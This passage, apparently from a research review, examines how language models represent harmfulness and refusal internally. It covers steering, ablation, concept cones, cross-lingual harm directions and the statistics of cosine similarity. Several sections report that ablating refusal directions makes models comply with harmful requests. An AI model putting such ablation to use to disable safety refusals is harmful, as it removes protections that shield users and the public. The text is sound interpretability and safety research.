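On a moderation test set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. It ranked an antisemitic passage among the least harmful in the hate category. Many of these texts are statements rather than requests, which may explain the failures. Adding a small number of harmful examples, such as 50, from the same source raised detection above 80% in every category for all three versions.

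The failures are a bigger problem for the claim that the harmfulness direction represents harm in general than for developers, who could add examples from each new source. If the direction works on a new source only after such examples are added, it may reflect what harmful requests in AdvBench have in common, or harm may not lie along a single direction.

### A shared harm direction across languages

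Another test uses languages in which models seldom refuse. If recognition and refusal are separate, a model might recognise a harmful request in such a language and answer it anyway. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for this in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few.

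The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They calculated the harmfulness direction as the difference between the model's mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured in the input. For the refusal direction, they compared replies in which the model refused with replies in which it complied, measured at the point where it refuses or complies. Zhao and colleagues relied on token position alone to separate refusal from harmfulness, whereas these researchers also used the model's responses.

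In the middle layers, the model represents harm in much the same way in every language. At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with English. A probe for the prompt's language was also least accurate there, at 40%, compared with over 95% near the start and end of the network. The signal was stronger in English, where the harmful and harmless averages were 37.4 units apart, compared with 22 to 25 for the other languages.

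The change that accompanies a refusal comes later and has a different direction. Its length grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer, and its cosine with the harmfulness direction was at most 0.10 at any layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages and that its uneven refusals arise later in its processing. The overlap between experts is consistent with this. English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18.

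Steering with the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the output. Adding the direction again at every token the model generated made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length changed about 13%. The refusal direction produced a refusal in at most one of five trials.

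Zhao and colleagues found almost the reverse, as their refusal direction was the more reliable of the two. Five trials are too few to be sure of the difference. If it is real, the late change in Sarvam-30B may reflect a refusal already under way rather than cause one.

Kompella and Mahajan studied one model in depth and checked parts of their account in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B also complied more often in Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%), and a late layer again contributed most to refusal. But they describe the near-perpendicular directions as specific to the first model. The version of Qwen3-30B-A3B they used doesn't write out its reasoning, so they couldn't use it to test their claims about how refusal develops during generation.

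Refusals are also harder to count in reasoning models, where searching for stock phrases is less reliable, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026). Kompella and Mahajan combined a phrase search with a language model as judge, and the two methods agreed on 38 of 39 sampled replies. This is reassuring, but they did not have people check the results on a large scale.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. The average refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in languages with abundant text online but 43.9% in six with little, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Yet a direction computed from the first group separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. This challenges the explanation that models refuse less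 in languages with little online text because they don't distinguish harmful requests well enough.

It doesn't establish two directions, though. Aziz and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues expect to find refusal. Ablating it reduced refusals and adding it restored many of them, so the same vector both separated harmful requests from harmless ones and controlled refusal. Harmful requests in the low-resource languages also scored lower along it, as we would expect if there were a single direction with a fixed threshold.

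## The case for more than two directions

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. A model may decline because a request leaves out necessary information, because the model can't process audio, or because the question assumes that the model has a body. If these refusals work differently inside the model, refusal may involve several directions. Recognition may too, since a model could represent a scam and a racist insult in different ways.

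### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, indeterminate, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 refused prompts from the category and on 32 harmless prompts it answered, measured at a closing marker just before the reply.

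The table gives the cosine similarities between five of these directions in Gemma.

| | Crimes | Advice | Treated as human | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Crimes | | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Advice | | | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Treated as human | | | | 0.46 |

Directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.97, so sampling noise doesn't explain the lower figures. Across all eleven categories, the directions formed two clusters, one for the seven safety and content policy categories and one for the other four.

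The directions also produce different styles of refusal. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma steered along the "treated as human" direction replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When steered along the "incomplete" direction, it said it couldn't understand the request. In a larger test with 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of Gemma's refusals along the "treated as human" direction cited its own limitations. The styles were less distinct in the other models. In Llama, for example, the "treated as human" direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

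To check whether these styles just follow the topics of the prompts, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewritings, three added only four to seven refusals of the intended kind, and two did not increase them. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, which seems too strong for such mixed results.

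### Why steering looks one-dimensional

Although the directions differ, Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds whichever direction they used. But different directions will have similar effects once a model refuses nearly everything, so weaker steering is more informative.

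Without steering, Llama refused 44% of the harmful test prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. Moderate steering along the seven safety and policy directions raised these figures to 56–60% and 30–33%. Steering along the other four directions raised them to 46–55% and 30–34%. The trade-offs are similar, but the safety and policy directions seem somewhat more selective.

A simple model shows how different directions could have nearly the same effect. Suppose that each category's direction is the sum of a shared refusal component $r$ and a component $c_k$ specific to the category:

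$$v_k = r + c_k .$$

If these components all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, any two of the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Joad and colleagues describe values of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. Steering along any $v_k$ adds the same amount of $r$, so the refusal rate rises by the same amount, while $c_k$ changes the wording of the refusal.

This partly supports the one-direction view, since refusal could depend on a single direction even though the vectors researchers extract for different categories are far apart. The category-specific components $c_k$ might also reflect recognition rather than refusal. Each contrast set compares refused prompts of one kind with ordinary answered ones, so $c_k$ could represent "this request is incomplete" rather than a separate way of refusing.

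Ablation has a different effect in this model. Suppose that a refused prompt from another category has the activation $r + c_j$. Ablating $v_k$ gives

$$r + c_j - \tfrac{1}{2}(r + c_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}r + c_j - \tfrac{1}{2}c_k ,$$

which leaves half of the refusal component. A direction could therefore cause refusals in every category when added but fail to prevent them when removed. In Gemma, ablating any one of the eleven directions ended at most 14% of the refusals in a pool drawn from all the categories.

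That result is weak evidence for eleven separate mechanisms, because it depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The direction from one sample of WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, ended 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while the direction from a differently selected sample ended 75.8%. In the main results, a direction from a mixture of all eleven categories ended 81.1%, but the detailed tables show that this mixture was restricted to short questions that the model refused clearly. Unrestricted mixtures averaged 43% to 46%.

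Joad and colleagues also looked for the shared component with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked the dictionary's entries by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 entries. This overlap supports a shared core, but only a few entries are active at once, so lists this long may include many that are hardly ever active. They also report that 878 to 893 entries were common to all eleven lists, which can't be right when some pairs of lists share fewer than 800.

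Ablating one safety direction in Gemma nearly eliminated refusals on hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and professional advice, but the model still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the four non-safety categories. Those refusals must depend partly on something else, which is hard to reconcile with a single refusal direction.

The other result comes from comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests. In the earlier two-axis example, the difference between refused and answered prompts is (0, 3) for both kinds of request. In Gemma, the difference for harmful requests and the difference for harmless ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.28. Refusing a harmless request may therefore be a partly different process from refusing a harmful one, although the refused and answered prompts may also have differed in topic, and some of the comparisons had few refused harmless prompts.

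### Concept cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) looks for several refusal directions without dividing requests into categories. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step to meet three requirements: adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. This optimises the vector's effect on behaviour directly, whereas a difference of means only describes how two groups of activations differ.

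They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone is the set of all combinations of some perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Bigl\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Bigr\} \setminus \{0\} .$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The cone excludes negative weights because moving backwards along a refusal direction would weaken refusal. During the search, the researchers tested the $b_i$ and random vectors between them, so that every direction in the cone would control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions.

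A cone doesn't by itself show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose that only one direction $r$ controls refusal and that it lies in the middle of a five-dimensional cone:

$$r = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + b_5}{\sqrt{5}} .$$

Every vector in the cone then has a cosine similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $r$. Adding any of them strongly enough would cause a refusal through $r$ alone, even though the five edges are perpendicular to one another. Ablation is harder to explain this way, because removing one edge removes only a fifth of the component along $r$. The ablation results are therefore better evidence for several directions than the steering results are, but they were less reliable in higher-dimensional cones, where more of the sampled directions had little effect.

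Wollschläger and colleagues also found that their optimised directions gave a better trade-off than the difference of means. With the optimised directions, models refused more harmful questions on XSTest for any given rate of refusing safe ones. So the nearly uniform trade-off that Joad and colleagues found may be a property of differences of means rather than of every direction that can produce a refusal.

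### Perpendicular but not independent

Even if two directions are perpendicular at one layer, later layers can use the first to change the second.

Ablating one direction can change a later layer's activation along another, even if the two directions are perpendicular. For example, suppose that an activation is (4, 1, 100), where the first two coordinates are its components along the two directions and the third stands for everything else. The next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (4, 3, 100). If we ablate the first direction beforehand, the activation is (0, 1, 100), and the next layer adds nothing. The activation's cosine similarity with the second direction is then 0.01 instead of 0.03.

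Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and ablating either one reduced the activations' similarity to the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

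$$\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \lambda\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \mu\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\bigr) .$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when the researcher ablates $\mu$ there and at the layers before it. Ablating either direction must leave the activations' similarity to the other unchanged. The example fails this test because ablating the first direction changes the similarity to the second, although ablating the second barely changes the similarity to the first.

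The researchers added a penalty for violating this condition and searched again. They found several directions that came close to satisfying it and still affected refusal more than random vectors did. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the earlier ones. Ablating several together in Gemma 2 2B had a larger effect than ablating one, with diminishing returns after about four. Ablating several differences of means from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions don't all duplicate one another.

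It is weaker evidence for several separate decisions to refuse, because two directions can be independent of each other and still both contribute to the same decision in a later layer. The penalty also covered only the last prompt token on harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. They also judged directions only by whether the model refused, so some of their "refusal directions" might encode recognition of sensitive content.

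### Kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of harm in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Harmfulness directions also differed between categories in Llama 2 and Llama 3, though less in Llama 2.

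The token positions could explain part of this contrast. The last instruction token varies between prompts, which adds noise to the harmfulness directions and lowers their similarity. Unlike Joad and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues don't report how similar two directions from the same category would be.

Their steering test is stronger evidence that the harmfulness directions differ. They reused the reply-inversion test, in which "No" means the model classifies a request as harmless. The requests all concerned hate, harassment or violence, and the researchers steered the model away from harmfulness using directions from different categories.

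| Source of the harmfulness direction | "No" answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100 |
| Adult content | 100 |
| Political campaigning | 32 |
| Average over all categories | 52 |

The averaged direction did much worse than the direction from the matching category. If the categories differed only through noise, it should have worked at least as well as the others. But the adult-content direction worked just as well as the matching one, so these categories don't each need their own direction. These results are the best across layers, so the highest figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

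Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divided the same collection more finely and got a very different result. They trained probes for 55 types of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. The probes read the output of the attention step, which gave better results than the residual stream. They then measured how many dimensions the probes' 55 weight vectors effectively occupied. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length.

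Despite the paper's title, this is evidence for one shared recognition direction. The probes differed slightly, but when Shah and colleagues grouped the probes' weight vectors automatically, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance.

Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so one direction doesn't hold all the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The new probes again mostly shared one direction, though less completely than the original ones.

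Both findings may have more to do with the prompts than with harm. There were only ten prompts for each type of harm, and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes could have learned a general difference in style between the two collections. Their accuracy averaged 65% on other datasets. Steering activations away from "harmful" raised the share of safe replies from 89% to as much as 100%. This is puzzling if the shared direction carries the recognition that leads to refusal, because steering away from it should then reduce refusals.

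### Where privacy fits

Researchers have also compared the directions for seven types of harm across 39 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from the start of training to the finished assistant. The directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were fairly similar throughout. The direction for privacy violations differed most from the others, and those for hate speech and discrimination fell in between. When developers trained the model to follow instructions, the privacy and hate-speech directions moved closer to a general harm direction but didn't merge with it.

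Privacy's distance from the other categories may partly reflect words or sentence structure, rather than a special way of recognising privacy violations. Some of this pattern was already visible before training, when the model couldn't have recognised anything. Even then, the privacy direction separated privacy violations from harmless prompts almost perfectly, including after the researchers had reworded the test prompts. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that a direction extracted from violent or criminal requests will track personal information.

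### Many ways to recognise, few ways to refuse

A model may have many recognition directions but only a few refusal directions, which would reconcile these results. Different layers or components would detect a scam, a threat or a missing detail, and their signals would feed into a few shared refusal mechanisms. This fits both the contrast that Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen2 and the high similarities (0.73 to 0.92) between the directions that Joad and colleagues computed for four SorryBench categories.

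There would have to be more than one refusal mechanism, because ablating the safety direction left many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests in place. Refusals of harmless requests may depend on yet another mechanism. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found could be further refusal mechanisms or separate recognition signals that lead to the same mechanism.

The main evidence against this account is that almost everything the 55 probes measured lay along one direction. But a large shared signal could coexist with smaller category-specific signals, and which of them matters would depend on the task. A detector could work well using only the shared signal, while changing the model's judgment of one kind of harm could require changing the signal specific to that category.

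A more direct test would ablate the recognition direction for one category and count refusals in every category. If the account is right, the model should stop refusing requests in that category and continue to refuse the others. Shah and colleagues came closest to this test by ablating all 55 of their harm directions at once. The share of safe replies to harmful requests rose slightly, from 89% to 91%, instead of falling. The probes may have missed the signals the model uses, or enough of those signals may have remained after the ablation for the model to keep refusing.

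## Whether low similarity shows that two directions are separate

Several of the arguments so far rest on low cosine similarity. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions, for example, have an average cosine of about 0.1 (0 is perpendicular) in Llama 2. How low a cosine must be to suggest that two directions are separate depends on how many dimensions the activations actually occupy. Directions from different tokens or layers may also be perpendicular because the model stores information differently there, whatever the directions represent.

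### What chance would give

Take two vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in a space of $k$ dimensions. Rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $k$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2(u, v)\right] = \frac{1}{k} .$$

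The cosine between two random directions in $k$ dimensions is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, 0.26 in 15 and 0.35 in 8. A cosine of 0.1 therefore suggests a real overlap in 4,096 dimensions, where it is more than six times the typical chance value. In 15 dimensions it is less than half the typical chance value, and unrelated directions often have a cosine at least that large in magnitude.

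*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) turns this into a rule that two directions count as overlapping only if their cosine similarity exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For Llama 2, the threshold would be 0.031. By that standard, the directions Zhao and colleagues found overlap, but only slightly.

Activations rarely spread evenly over all their dimensions, however, so the right number to put in the formula is usually smaller than $d$. One estimate of it is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal axis, then

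$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

The participation ratio (PR) is $k$ when there are $k$ equal variances $\lambda_i$. With variances of 98, 1 and 1 it is about 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis. If random vectors scatter in the same way as the activations, the cosine between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$ in size, because their dot product has a mean square of $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ and their squared lengths each average $\sum_i \lambda_i$.

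*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a Llama model layer's contributions to the residual stream are concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between adjacent layers' contributions on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice what random directions in all 4,096 dimensions would give. A cosine of 0.1 still stands out, since it is about three times that standard deviation.

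Some models' activations are far more dominated by a few dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced most of the cosine similarity between words' vectors in earlier language models to a few "rogue" dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports that one dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B and another for 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. Among random directions drawn with the same covariance as Qwen's activations, one pair in twenty had a cosine above 0.995. The same cutoff was 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo 3 7B, which has no such dominant dimension. Even a cosine of 0.9 between two raw directions in Qwen would therefore be little evidence that they represent the same thing. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation largely fixes this, though it can also shrink differences that matter.

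### What two estimates of one direction would give

To judge whether a cosine is low, researchers need to know both the similarity expected by chance and how similar two estimates of the same direction would be. They can measure the latter by splitting their prompts in half and comparing the directions extracted from each half. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* reports a similarity of 0.91 or higher between halves for most concepts, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for some vectors extracted from images. With estimates as noisy as those image vectors, a cosine of 0.5 would be compatible with a single underlying direction.

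Joad and colleagues provide a fairly clean example because they took all the directions at one token and one layer. They computed a refusal direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, then recomputed it from small random samples of the same prompts. The recomputed directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. A direction computed by comparing refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the original.

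This cosine is lower than even the two-direction view predicts. In the earlier two-axis example, the first contrast gives (2, 3) and the second gives (0, 3). Their cosine is 0.83 because both include refusal. The topics of the 32 refused harmless prompts may explain part of the difference.

The choice of prompts greatly affects the similarity. When Joad and colleagues computed the first contrast from a different, larger pool, its cosine with the original was only about 0.53, though the two should be the same direction. A cosine of 0.96 is therefore too demanding a standard for directions from different collections. The direction for harmless refusals still fell well below 0.53, at about 0.15.

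### Different layers and different tokens

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) show how much the layer alone can change a direction. They compared social media posts about self-harm with other posts and extracted a direction at the last token of every layer in four small models. Directions from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the model and dataset. Directions from the first and last thirds of the layers had an average similarity of only 0.14 to 0.38.

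The concept, the posts and the token were the same throughout, so a cosine of 0.14 between directions from different depths can't mean that the researchers had found two concepts. The early directions may partly track wording, since probes for self-harm were most accurate near the end of each network. If they do, that is further evidence that the same contrast can pick up different things at different depths.

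*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that directions from different layers can be compared because every layer adds to one residual stream, so all directions belong to the same space. This makes the cosine well defined, but a model may still represent a concept along different directions at different layers. In the paper's results for Gemma 3 12B, vectors from three sets of questions had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, while a fourth vector, taken from layer 3, aligned with none of them.

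Comparing directions taken from different tokens raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model represents harm along axis 1 at the last instruction token. While processing the closing markers, it copies this signal to axis 2 at the last prompt token, where a high enough value produces a refusal. A researcher who takes the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the last prompt token gets (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular even though they carry the same signal.

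Extracting the harmfulness direction at both tokens would help show whether the low similarity between harmfulness and refusal comes from the change of token. If the two harmfulness directions also have a cosine near 0.1, it does. In Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS-20B, harmfulness and refusal looked far more alike at one token than across two, which suggests such an effect, though overlapping prompts exaggerate it.

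### The narrow space where the model decides

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a companion paper to *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments*, examines both problems in four open models. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether a model's refusals draw on the same internal content as its moral judgments. The author computed the refusal direction at the "decision site", a marker token near the end of the chat template, just before the reply. The author computed a second direction at the same token by comparing activations before an approving verdict on a scenario with those before a disapproving one.

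The activations at this token occupy very few effective dimensions, with participation ratios of 14.7 in OLMo 3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. The ratios were generally several times higher at tokens within the text. A small sample of prompts can make the ratio look too low, so Reblitz-Richardson also shuffled each dimension's values across prompts, which removes the correlations between dimensions but keeps their variances. The shuffled ratios were 12 to 24 times higher, so the narrowness doesn't come only from using few prompts. It is probably partly because the marker is the same in every prompt, which gives its activations fewer sources of variation.

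In a space with so few dimensions, the cosines between random directions are large. The table compares the cosine between the refusal and moral judgment directions with the 95th percentile for random pairs.

| Model | Effective dimensions | $1/\sqrt{k}$ | Refusal and moral judgment | 95% level for random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
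| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The values for OLMo and Llama show that refusal and moral judgment are not the same direction at this token, but they can't show that training has pushed the two apart, or rule out a moderate relationship between them. Reblitz-Richardson treats the values as a sign of "active separation" because they lie below the random level. That claim is too strong, since with a typical chance cosine of 0.26, about three random pairs in ten would have a cosine of 0.10 or less in absolute value. The result for Qwen is weaker still, because it also depends on rescaling the dimensions.

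A second measurement failed its control. Reblitz-Richardson extracted moral directions from three collections of stories and judgments, and measured how much of one direction lay in the subspace spanned by the other two. Within the prompt text, 52% to 64% of its length lay in that subspace. At OLMo's decision site the share was 40% to 47%, below the 95% level of 56% for random directions. The measurement therefore could not distinguish a known moral direction from a random one at that token, so a low share for the refusal direction there would not show that it is separate from the moral directions.

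For a subspace of $r$ dimensions inside a space of $k$ effective dimensions, the expected share is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{14.7}} \approx 0.45 .$$

The main paper presents this figure, the 56% level and a third random baseline as "three independent estimates" of the same narrowness. The companion paper more cautiously calls their agreement a consistency check, because 0.45 predicts a mid-range value, whereas 56% is an upper extreme.

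Moral content is easy to detect within the text, but the refusal and judgment directions exist only at the decision site, so moral content and refusal can't be reliably compared at any single token. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes perpendicularity between them as "architecturally favored", meaning that we should expect it before looking at any particular concept.

The same reasoning applies to the low cosine similarity that Zhao and colleagues found between the harmfulness and refusal directions. They took the two directions from different tokens, which would tend to produce a low cosine. Their reply-inversion test doesn't depend on the cosine.

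### The interchange test

A causal test can avoid comparing angles. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of requests that are similar on the surface but differ morally, such as one asking for help to embezzle from an employer and one asking for help to manage the employer's money honestly. The test replaces part of the model's internal activity on one request with the matching activity from the other, and measures how much this raises or lowers the model's tendency to refuse and its tendency to make a disapproving judgment.

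The replacement can be limited to a few directions. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two requests and $P_k$ keeps only the components along the first $k$ moral directions, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_A + P_k (h_B - h_A) .$$

Dividing the effect of this partial patch by the effect of swapping everything gives a transfer score:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift caused by swapping } k \text{ directions}}{\text{shift caused by swapping everything}} .$$

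A score of 0 means that the $k$ directions carry none of the information that affects the outcome, and a score of 1 means that they carry all of it. Moral judgment serves as a control. If a patch changes the judgment but not the refusal, the patch evidently transferred the moral content, and the refusal did not depend on it. This holds whether or not the two directions are perpendicular.

The main results come from OLMo 3 7B and 42 pairs of requests.

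| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping random directions had almost no effect on either outcome. Swapping more moral directions kept shifting the judgment further, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction gave a refusal score of 0.33, at least as high as the score from swapping all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a signal of harm and only slightly on the rest of what the model represents about right and wrong.

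A score of 0.33 leaves about two thirds of the effect unexplained by the harm direction, and 76% of it lies outside the 16 moral directions. The test shows that harm accounts for most of the moral content that influences refusal, but not what the larger remainder is. After harm was removed from the moral directions, a patch still had a small effect on refusal, but it was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

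The gap between judgment and refusal is also less certain than the table suggests. Refusal clearly levelled off in the first 23 pairs. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on 19 new pairs, the gap had the same sign but the result was inconclusive. All the analyses share one set of judgment scores, so the new pairs gave no new measurement of judgment. In a direct comparison of how far a patch of moral directions moved judgment and refusal, the estimated difference was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

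These scores measure positions along internal directions, not what the model writes. In one set of requests graded by harmful intent, OLMo refused only about 17% even at the most serious level, so there were few refusals to measure.

In an ablation experiment on OLMo, removing the moral judgment direction at one layer increased refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, while removing any of five random directions changed nothing. Removing the refusal direction did not noticeably affect the accuracy of moral judgments. So two directions with a cosine of 0.10 can still be connected, at least one way. It is unclear why removing the moral judgment direction increased refusals.

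### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The result was very different in Llama 3.1 8B. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped moral content at layer 12, the transfer score was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, while the harm direction alone reached only 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral content in general. Ablating its refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on 48 moral judgment questions from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions of the same size left it at about 75%.

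Yet Llama, the model in which refusal and moral judgment are most entangled, had the lowest cosine in the earlier table, at 0.08. OLMo had almost the same cosine, but the interchange test suggests that its refusal and judgment draw on different content. The cosines did not reflect this difference between the models, even allowing for the fact that Llama's cosine comes from layer 16 and the interchange scores from layer 12.

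Reblitz-Richardson moved the test to layer 12 because the scores were unusable at layer 16, where Llama's refusal was apparently already determined. At layer 12, OLMo scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much smaller gap than at layer 16. The two models therefore still differ in these data, but less sharply than comparing each at the layer that works best for it would suggest.

Qwen2.5 7B fell in between. Its refusal score was 0.54 with 16 moral directions and 0.38 with harm alone, so its refusals seem to depend on more than harm. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether refusal depended on as wide a range of moral content as judgment did.

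For GPT-OSS-20B, there are only similarities and no interchange test. While the model was writing out its reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm. These figures are consistent with refusal depending on harm, but they can't establish that it does.

An experiment on GPT-OSS also shows that movement within a narrow space can mean little. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that presented a harmful request as acceptable, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and its activations at the decision site shifted away from refusal along the refusal direction. But the shift was just as large along about one in five random directions, so Reblitz-Richardson withdrew it as evidence and kept only the change in behaviour.

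The work deserves moderate weight. The author set out the analysis in advance, recorded later changes publicly and released the data behind the figures, and the papers report results that failed. But the papers are preprints by one person, and nobody else has repeated the experiments. The claim that refusal depends narrowly on harm rests on one model and 42 pairs, and the result was different in Llama. The warning about cosines is better supported, because the chance baseline is simple mathematics and the narrowness at the decision site appeared in all four models.

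### When the refusal direction appears

Cosines can be informative when a study reports both ends of the scale, as Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of training stages does. The developers of OLMo 3 released checkpoints from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could extract a harmful-versus-harmless direction from the base model and compare it with the refusal direction of the finished assistant. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155.

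Random directions with matching covariance stayed below 0.07 in 95% of cases, so the overlap is about twice what chance would explain. At the other end, directions from two halves of the same prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99 for each model. The usual correction for noise is to divide by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

$$\frac{0.155}{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.156 .$$

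Noise therefore explains almost none of the gap between 0.155 and 1. The base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction, and most of the direction forms later. Across 13 saved versions from late in pretraining, the precursor stabilised, but its cosine similarity with the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

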